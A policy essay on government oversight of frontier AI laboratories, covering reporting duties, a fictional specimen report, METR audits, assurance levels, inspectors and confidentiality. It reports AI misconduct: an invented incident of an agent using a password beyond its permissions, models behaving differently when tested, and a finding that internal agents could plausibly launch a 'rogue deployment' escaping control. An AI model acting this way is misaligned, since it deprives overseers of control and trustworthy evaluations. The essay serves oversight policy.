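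Congress needs information less often. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the regulator publish a yearly report combining figures from all the companies. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of both houses on automated AI research, and that committee would be an obvious audience for the report.

### A specimen report

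The monthly report below is from a fictional laboratory, Tarn AI, and its figures are invented. Every line in such a report should inform a decision, so the second column names the decision for each.

| Tarn AI (invented): report for March 2027, filed 9 April | Government decision |
|---|---|
| **Models in use:** T-5, on sale since November. T-6, used by 640 staff since 9 March, no release date. Notice of T-6 filed 15 March. | Whether to ask for access to T-6 now |
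| **Capability:** on a fixed set of research tasks, T-5 completes 44% without help and T-6 completes 61%. | Whether to test T-6 ahead of other companies' models |
| **Efficiency:** reaching a fixed score takes half the compute it took in September. The previous halving took nine months. | Whether to review the legal compute threshold early |
| **Research compute:** training runs 45%, experiments directed by people 30%, autonomous agents 17% (9% in December), safety 8%. | Whether to send examiners to look at research automation |
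| **Human review:** people read 4% of agents' changes to training code. Reviewers missed 3 of 20 planted faults. | Whether to require more checking before agents change that code |
| **Incidents:** an agent used a password outside its permissions for 40 minutes. No data left the network. | Whether to warn other laboratories |
| **Next six months:** one run above 10^26 FLOP, starting in June. | How many testers to reserve, and whether to inspect security first |
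| **Not measured:** whether T-6 could help someone make a biological weapon. Test due 30 April. | Whether to order the test sooner |
| **Changes in method since last report:** none. | Whether officials can compare these figures with February's |

The third and fourth lines show that agents' share of compute nearly doubled in three months and that efficiency now doubles every six months instead of every nine. Agents may have sped up Tarn's research, but it's also possible that Tarn's people had the important idea last summer, or that the new method works well only on very large runs. The report justifies a phone call and probably an examination, but not stopping anything.

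Only the first two lines were urgent, and most of their content should already have been in the notice of 15 March. The rest could wait for the monthly report without much loss.

### Is it too much work?

Companies object that reporting takes time away from research and that small firms suffer most. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for rules that create no unnecessary barriers for startups, researchers and developers who build on frontier models. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* says any rules should stay "lightweight and flexible" and apply only to the largest developers.

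High thresholds solve most of the problem for small firms. The cost looks modest for a large laboratory. As a rough guess, suppose ten people each spend a week on every monthly report. That is 120 weeks of work a year, or about two and a half full-time jobs. At $500,000 a job, that is $1.25 million, a little over 1 per cent of the $100 million in training costs that would bring a company under the blueprint. The share would be much smaller for the leading laboratories. Laboratories also collect much of the information already. Anthropic voluntarily published the share of its research that AI leads and the number of agents at work, as International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026) reported in September.

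Some reporting burdens are harder to dismiss. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that long tests of AI agents are difficult to run reliably and need a lot of computing, so they would require scores only at major updates or every 90 days. Companies may also have to send similar material to California, New York, Brussels and Washington in four different formats. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let a federal filing satisfy a state duty that covers the same conduct and is no stricter. Amodei prefers a federal minimum that states may exceed, which would leave more duplication. A common form would save companies more work than cutting a few questions would. The objection that reporting is too burdensome would also become stronger if legislators lowered the compute threshold.

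### What if companies stop measuring?

A company that must report what it finds has a reason not to test its models. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint, the four business days begin when the company *discovers* a material change. A laboratory can therefore delay the deadline by putting off tests of a new model, and may never face one if it never tests. The law should instead start the reporting period when staff first use the model, and require a short set of tests within a fixed number of days.

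A laboratory can't avoid some measurements, because it needs pretraining loss to know whether a run is working, compute accounts to plan the next one, and test scores to compete. It could much more easily stop testing whether its models can help make weapons, whether reviewers catch planted faults, or how much AI really speeds up its staff. A legal minimum should therefore concentrate on tests like these. The "not measured" line in the specimen is also meant to discourage gaps, since a company would have to admit each one in writing and give a date for filling it.

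The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation also tries to make honest reporting safer. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep the required records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone, and they could correct honest mistakes. But the blueprint gives no immunity under state law, so a truthful report could still help a state attorney general build a case. Legislators could bar prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts in other ways. That would keep companies liable for harm without making candid companies easier to sue than others.

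Rewarding disclosure is a weaker tool than requiring it, because the companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to decline the reward. The RISE Act, a Senate bill, would have protected AI developers from some lawsuits if they published details of their models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, advised on the bill and tentatively endorsed it. But the group's Daniel Kokotajlo warned that a company could accept the liability and keep its secrets, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. He also feared that firms would redact too much, and that 30 days between release and disclosure could be too long in a crisis.

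## How can a government check what a laboratory reports?

If Tarn AI, the fictional laboratory in the specimen report, had filed a false one, it could have exaggerated how often people review its agents' work, hidden an improvement in its training methods, or left out a third model, T-7, that a few dozen staff were already using. An official who had only the report would have had no reason to suspect any of this.

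Outsiders can check a laboratory in varying depth by reading its internal documents, testing its models, interviewing its staff, examining its data, or working permanently on its premises. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has tried each of these methods at one or more American companies, always with the company's permission. Much of what the public knows about how well these methods work comes from METR's experience.

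### Documents

A reviewer who can read a company's internal documents can compare them with its public statements. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR (2026) read a later report in the same way, which led it to criticize Anthropic's staff survey.

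Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a better example of what such a review can catch. In public, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under twofold. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

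The public sentence was defensible because the central estimate was below two. But two is the threshold in Anthropic's risk assessments, and someone reading the public version would have thought the company was further from it than its staff did. Document review is good at catching this kind of selective wording. At Tarn, a reviewer might also find T-7 in a compute plan or a security memo, unless the company withheld every document that mentioned it.

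### Tests

Testing a model can expose a false claim about what it can do. If Tarn reported that T-6 completed 61 per cent of its research tasks and an outside tester measured 80 per cent, the difference would need an explanation. Models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a reassuring result is less trustworthy than an alarming one. Testing also covers only the models that the laboratory hands over.

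The largest exercise of this kind so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary, divides the work into four phases. Each company first shared its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and answered detailed questions about how staff used and monitored such models. METR then ran its tests and wrote a private report for each company. In April the companies reviewed the claims METR wanted to publish and could redact them, and in May METR published a single report on all four companies.

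METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The study was weaker evidence about hidden models. URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, says the companies themselves confirmed that they had shared their best models. METR found none of these significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented as of 19 May, about two months after the assessment period ended. This fits the estimate that internal models are about two months ahead, but it would fit equally well if one company had withheld a better model.

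Any company could also have left the study without METR disclosing that it had taken part. METR probably had to offer this to get four competitors to join. But a reader can't tell whether a fifth company looked at its private report and dropped out.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Interviews can reveal that staff don't follow a written policy, and a stray remark may reveal a model missing from the documents. Internal data are harder to misrepresent. Tarn's training records would show whether its methods had improved, regardless of what its managers had reported.

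METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The data also covered pretraining and reinforcement learning, unreleased models' test scores, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes.

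METR asked whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. It concluded that on well-specified tasks, which software or another model can grade, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

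| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes every developer's models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the last figure. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

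METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at twice its old speed with AI's help and about 1.2 times its old speed without it. METR was much less sure of AI's share than of the acceleration itself, and thought that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, that would stop the acceleration.

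Access to internal data changed the result. Mowshowitz points out that including the unreleased models defeats the argument that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Someone who looked only at released models could still make that argument. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

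The public can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe them publicly. So a few outsiders have seen the figure that outside researchers have spent years trying to infer. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report.

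METR disclosed, as it had the right to, that its findings depended on hidden evidence, so the redactions aren't a reason to think its conclusion wrong. But they leave readers relying on the judgement of a small team whose members partly disagreed. The published evidence also relies on benchmarks that Anthropic's models have nearly mastered, and progress on tidy tasks may be a poor guide to progress on messier work. A twofold acceleration is a reasonable central estimate, but a government should want to see the redacted evidence before basing a law on it.

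### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), because readers of an audit need to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. At the lowest level, the auditor takes most of the company's claims on trust, while at the highest, the auditor assumes that a rich and determined company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
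|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed models |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring equipment |
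| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Even fairly small hidden runs; secret copies without safeguards | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

By these definitions, the Frontier Risk Report was close to AAL-1 on the question of hidden models, because METR had to trust the companies to say which models were their best. The study at Anthropic looks more like AAL-2, since it lasted months and drew on direct evidence.

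An auditor working below AAL-3 could not expect to find Tarn's T-7. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible late that year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. Those are sensible first steps for checking safety practices, but they would not solve the problem of undisclosed models.

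Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. A laboratory may retrain a model the week after an auditor approves it, so they propose combining occasional deep reviews with reviews after major events and continuous automated checks. Many of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger market. However, their account of what the cheaper audits miss does not seem intended to promote audits.

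### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors on private premises since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each nuclear power plant. Plant owners must give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. The inspectors walk around the plant, read its logs and watch safety tests. They report to the commission, which can fine the owner or order a reactor to shut down. The commission moves inspectors to a new site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

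The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. By law, they may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The examiner in charge of a large bank normally leaves that post after five years. Senior examiners may not work for a bank they supervised until a year after leaving the agency.

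Both systems have failed badly at times. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully reported them. The plant's operator had also given the NRC false information.

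In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London while about 65 examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency worked at the bank. Senate investigators found that the bank had left important data on these trades out of its regular reports, and that the examiners had failed to follow up on missing reports. A fixed reporting schedule lets a regulator see when a report is missing, but its examiners still have to check.

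Examiners can also become too friendly with a bank. The OCC's examiner in charge at Riggs Bank in Washington took a job with the bank in 2002. Two years later, a Senate investigation revealed that Riggs had helped the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet hide money, and that the OCC had been slow to act. Congress then introduced the one-year wait.

A resident inspector at Tarn would have a good chance of hearing about T-7 in everyday conversation, which a quarterly review can't provide. But it would be harder to decide what to do about it than at a power plant. A reactor has a fixed design and written limits for temperature and pressure, so an inspector can check readings against them. AI research has no written limit on how fast it may go, a laboratory's methods change every week, and the evidence is in more code and chat messages than one person could read. The inspector would need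 to be a capable AI researcher, and would be very valuable to a competitor after leaving the job.

A nuclear reactor needs a licence and a national bank needs a charter, so an owner who refused to admit inspectors could lose the right to operate. An AI laboratory needs neither, so Congress would have to create a right of entry and a penalty large enough to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

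Monitoring laboratories would be easier in one respect, because there are only a handful of leading American AI companies, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to staff more than 50 sites.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic has begun a voluntary version of permanent presence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he supported the idea too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic and other companies had also signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

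According to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, METR's six-member team has company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to having resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions, only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

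These terms are stricter than those of the November assessment, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. How much stricter they are depends on the architecture category, because a company could probably classify much of its algorithmic progress as architecture. METR's next report should show how Anthropic interprets the rule.

Other evaluators are at earlier stages. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and is in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a larger project, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic admits that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see, how they should report it or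 who should pay them.

Accenture is an awkward choice under Anthropic's own criteria. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the products it evaluates. METR fits the criteria better because it runs on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models.

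The evaluators also have less power than the bank comparison suggests. An OCC examiner can question a reluctant executive under oath, while METR's team can only ask questions under an arrangement that Anthropic can end.

### Whistleblowers

An employee who knows about T-7 can reveal it even if every document Tarn hands over is in order. Legal protection for such employees is patchy. California's SB 53 protects only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, though it also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on any investigation. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs an online channel for them. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, was meant to give AI workers across the United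 States a right to report serious dangers to federal authorities.

A reporting duty would strengthen whistleblower protection. If the law required Tarn to list its models, leaving out T-7 would be a violation, and ordinary whistleblower laws would cover any engineer who reported it.

Private contracts can still deter people from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the threat after journalists found out. A monitoring law could make such terms unenforceable against anyone who talks to the regulator.

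A government could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases above $1 million. Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for people who reveal stolen models or computing that a laboratory has not accounted for. An AI researcher may have millions of dollars in company shares to lose, so a small reward would not persuade many to report a laboratory.

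Tips are useful only if officials act on them. By early 2010 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints at Wells Fargo about abuses of the bank's sales targets. A later OCC review found that the agency had not followed them up properly, and the scandal over fake customer accounts became public years later.

### Cloud and chip records

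Laboratories rent much of their computing, so other companies hold records that can confirm or contradict a report. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. Chip makers know what they shipped, and electricity bills show how much power the machines used, which limits how much computing they could have done. An examiner can add up these figures and ask the laboratory what it used the computing for. Brundage and colleagues call this *compute accounting*.

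It works best for large omissions. Suppose Tarn has 500,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days:

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP

If Tarn's records account for 92 per cent of this, the missing 8 per cent is about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train a model above the American threshold. An examiner would have to account for nearly everything to rule out such a run, but some loss is normal because chips break down and jobs crash.

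Tarn could also report the full amount of computing it used but mislabel what it was for, for example by describing T-7's training as a batch of experiments. Catching this would take detailed logs. Brundage and colleagues hope for cryptographic records, or "proof of training", that tie a finished model to the computing that produced it, but these belong to levels of assurance that aren't yet achievable. At lower levels, they expect auditors to take most claims about compute on trust.

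Cloud providers' records are also less independent of the laboratories than they look. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so for its models the cloud provider and the laboratory are the same company. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, both of which have invested in it. Even complete records would not show a better training method like Chinchilla's.

### Consent and staffing

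Outside assessors now depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess. Midway through METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny. The check would have covered the same subject as Anthropic's published figure for safety's share of compute. METR had not reached a conclusion about the split, so the decision is not evidence that the published figure is false. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. Doing so would carry some risk for METR, which acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

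People also move between evaluators and laboratories. One member of the METR team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without this conflict to review that person's work. Similar cases are bound to recur because the field is so small.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making outside evaluation compulsory, with either accredited private auditors or public bodies doing the work. A legal right of access would remove the need for consent, but public bodies are short of people who could use it. METR already works with the UK AI Security Institute, belongs to a consortium run by NIST and gives technical help to the EU AI Office, according to its website. If governments made evaluation compulsory now, they and the companies would need the same few experts. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging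 Face, said that evaluators' skill and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Keeping a team the size of METR's at six laboratories all year would take only 15 people. At $500,000 per position, that would cost $7.5 million, or three quarters of CAISI's current budget, not including any testing of models for hacking or biological weapons capabilities. AAL-3 audits of the same six companies, at several million dollars each, would cost more than the whole budget.

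Recruiting those 15 people may be harder than finding the money. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, and a leading laboratory can offer an experienced researcher several times as much. The OCC sets its own salaries and charges banks for supervising them, and the NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Congress could fund laboratory examiners the same way. The companies would pay for their own inspection, but they could not choose the inspectors or cut off the money after a critical report.

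## Who should see the information, and how can it be protected?

An examiner who can check a laboratory's figures can also understand its methods, and may remember them after leaving. Stealing a model means copying a very large file, but some methods are short enough to memorize. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla result was that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, whereas its earlier model Gopher was trained on about one. A rival who heard this before publication could have used it in the next training run. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), protection for algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than protection for model weights.

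### Pace and method

A government that wants to know how fast research is moving mostly needs rates, shares and scores. For example, an official could have learned how much the compute needed to match the language model Gopher had fallen without learning why. The network design, the mix of training text and the code reveal the method, and a rival could use them directly.

Figures about pace still reveal some information. DeepSeek published a working method for reasoning models four months after OpenAI released o1, although OpenAI had not published its own. Knowing that the approach worked was probably much of what DeepSeek needed. More detailed figures reveal more, as the table shows.

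| Information | What officials learn | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | The pace of algorithmic progress | That a gain exists, and its rough size |
| The same fall, split between data, design and post-training | What is driving progress | Where to look for the gain |
| Agents' share of research compute | How much research AI does | The laboratory's strategy, in outline |
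| Date and size of the next large run | When to have testers ready | When to expect a new product |
| Loss at several sizes of model | Whether chips or methods caused a gain | Whether the method is worth copying |
| Training code and data mix | Whether the other figures are true | The advance itself |

Charnock and colleagues also worry that if a laboratory visibly moved compute towards internal research, its competitors would feel pressure to do the same. They suggest publishing normalised figures, such as this year's compute as a multiple of last year's, and releasing some facts only after a short delay. A delay of about six months would probably limit the harm to a laboratory, since open models catch up with closed ones in three to ten months. Anthropic has been more cautious, and had METR leave estimates of algorithmic progress out of the published assessment.

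Officials can read a report on the pace of a laboratory's AI development without seeing the laboratory's methods, but anyone auditing the report needs to see at least some of those methods.

### The possible recipients

| Recipient | Main advantage | Main drawback | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agency | Can judge hacking ability and keep secrets | Has its own uses for what it learns | Models to test, incident reports |
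| Civilian regulator | Can publish findings and explain decisions | Few experts, weaker security | Pace figures, notices of new models |
| Independent assessor | Expertise, and can work inside the laboratory | Small field with close ties to the companies | Methods, without taking copies |
| Legislators | Can check what the agencies do | Little technical staff | Unredacted summaries |
| Allied governments | A second opinion; face the same dangers | Another place for leaks | Models to test, shared results |
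| Rival laboratories | Understand the material best | Would use it | At most, access to models |
| The public | Many people can spot mistakes | Includes every adversary | Delayed or combined figures |

Civilian agencies routinely handle company secrets. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) mentions inspectors in drug factories, tax authorities who read financial records, and antitrust officials who subpoena commercial data. In those fields, the law already establishes what firms must do, and therefore what officials need to see. Governments have not yet decided what AI laboratories must do, which is a reason to give officials a short list of figures before granting them a general right to inspect.

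The United States has given its security agencies the stronger position. After the June executive order, some officials thought a new group would duplicate CAISI's work, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about access moving out of open politics. A civilian regulator could send the NSA information about hacking and keep the rest where courts and legislators can access it more easily.

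Members of Congress are an unusual case because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they reveal in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. A laboratory would see this protection as a risk of leaks, but it also lets legislators expose an agency that abuses its access.

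### The dispute over British testers

On 24 September 2026, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

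An administration official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. That is a sensible reason for a short head start, since a model that finds security flaws is most dangerous to people who haven't fixed them. The official gave Politico a broader reason too: "Because they're American companies."

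The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had then dropped the request. Reuters got no immediate comment from the companies or the president's representatives for its story on the reversal, which the Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The request probably made testing worse while it lasted. UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, and British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones. The episode also showed that Britain's access depends on the goodwill of companies and another government. A written agreement could let the US test first but limit its head start to, say, a week. Even that agreement would cover only models close to release, and Britain would still have no right to see reports on the pace of research inside American laboratories.

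### Leaks and espionage

A government database of every laboratory's progress would be a better target for spies than any one laboratory. In 2016 hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's system for company filings and took unpublished earnings reports, which traders used to make more than $4 million. A leak could also speed up the AI race that officials were trying to monitor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that if monitoring leaks information, developers might learn of competitors' breakthroughs and use them.

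The law offers some protection. California exempts SB 53's risk summaries from public-records requests. Federal law exempts trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and makes it a crime for officials to reveal them without authority. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. These rules stop journalists and competitors from obtaining the files by requesting them, but they don't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them.

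The June executive order also calls for confidentiality, security against insiders, and protection of intellectual property when laboratories share models. But by its own terms, it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A laboratory whose secrets leaked would need a separate contract or another law to sue under.

For stronger protection, examiners could read code and training records on an isolated computer in a secure room at the laboratory and take no copies away. This would protect model weights, datasets and large codebases. It would do much less to protect an idea like Chinchilla's, which examiners could remember. Barring them from working for competitors for a year or two would only delay the risk that they take the idea to one.

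No safeguard is fully convincing for people who must see a laboratory's methods, so the best protection is to let few people see them and to keep them out of government files. Someone who stole those files would then learn which laboratory was ahead, but not how it got there. The added risk of leaks also looks modest compared with the existing risk, since dozens of researchers who know the same ideas already move between rival laboratories each year.

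### Favouritism and secret rules

Information about internal models gives officials power over companies, and the Trump administration has already intervened company by company. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and about two months later the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass that designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a June directive ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

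CNBC's sources said that by July officials were also deciding which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models early, though the White House called participation voluntary. The companies had previously made those decisions themselves, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that businesses that wanted to join had trouble learning the rules. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS quoted from Politico.

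People other than the president's opponents share this complaint. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, calls the June order a de facto and involuntary preapproval regime. Regular reports on the pace of research would make such a regime more powerful. An official who knew that one laboratory was about to overtake another could time an export control to prevent it, warn the competitor, or buy shares.

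A statute could require the same reports from every company above a published threshold. It could also require the government to give written reasons for any decision, log who opens each report, and allow a quick appeal to a court. Just Security argues that courts would soon block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. Congress could also have companies send the reports to a body with no say over contracts or exports. CAISI doesn't currently qualify, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls on Anthropic.

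These safeguards would work fairly well against formal decisions, but they are not convincing protection against informal government pressure, such as a phone call. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after a request, so it had no order to challenge in court. A company that depends on government contracts may also prefer not to complain.

### Military advantage

Officials who learn that an internal model is good at hacking may want to use it. The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos while the company withheld the model from the public, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*. The model may have helped the agency protect American networks, but the agency also breaks into foreign ones.

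The NSA's work of breaking into computer systems has conflicted before with its work of protecting them. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and used a hacking tool that exploited it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and a month later attackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals. The United States has a written process for deciding whether to reveal such flaws or keep them secret, but the NSA runs its secretariat and individual decisions are normally secret.

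Congress could limit the use of laboratory reports to safety and defence, and have its intelligence committees check that agencies comply. Legal limits of this kind have failed in an emergency. American census records were confidential until a wartime law lifted the protection in 1942, and the Census Bureau then gave the names of Japanese Americans in Washington to the Secret Service. The intelligence committees can object to misuse, but they mostly work in secret too. Neither safeguard is convincing for an agency that has a strong military reason to use what it knows. It is more practical to send such an agency less information, and figures on the pace of AI development have little direct military use.

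### Trade secrets and free speech

American companies can also go to court to challenge the disclosure of their trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. AI companies depend on trade secret protection more than most. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that patents rarely cover abstract methods and that model weights lack the human authorship copyright requires.

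The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. Pesticide makers had given data to the Environmental Protection Agency during a period when the law promised secrecy. The court held that the agency could not use one company's data from that period to approve a competitor's product without compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. One judge in the majority reasoned that publication destroys all of a secret's value, while the other used a looser test that weighs the owner's losses and reasonable expectations.

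A duty to report confidentially to a regulator should be much easier to defend than a duty to publish, because the information stays secret. But a promise of confidentiality leads companies to expect it, and the courts protected that expectation in *Monsanto*. A legislature that wants to publish pace figures after six months should therefore write that into the law before companies file anything. Musser also recommends an arbitration process for compensation, which would make a court less likely to strike down the whole law.

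Companies may label too much information a trade secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that many simply assert trade secrecy, and that outsiders can't test the claim without some disclosure. An article in Lawfare proposes a public-interest exception to trade-secret exemptions in transparency bills. A regulator could also read a company's full disclosure in confidence and decide whether the public version withholds too much.

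The First Amendment is the less predictable obstacle, because a law that makes a company describe itself compels speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts choose among. Under the most lenient test, courts usually uphold factual and uncontroversial disclosures about a product. Under the middle test, the government must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. Laws rarely survive the strictest test.

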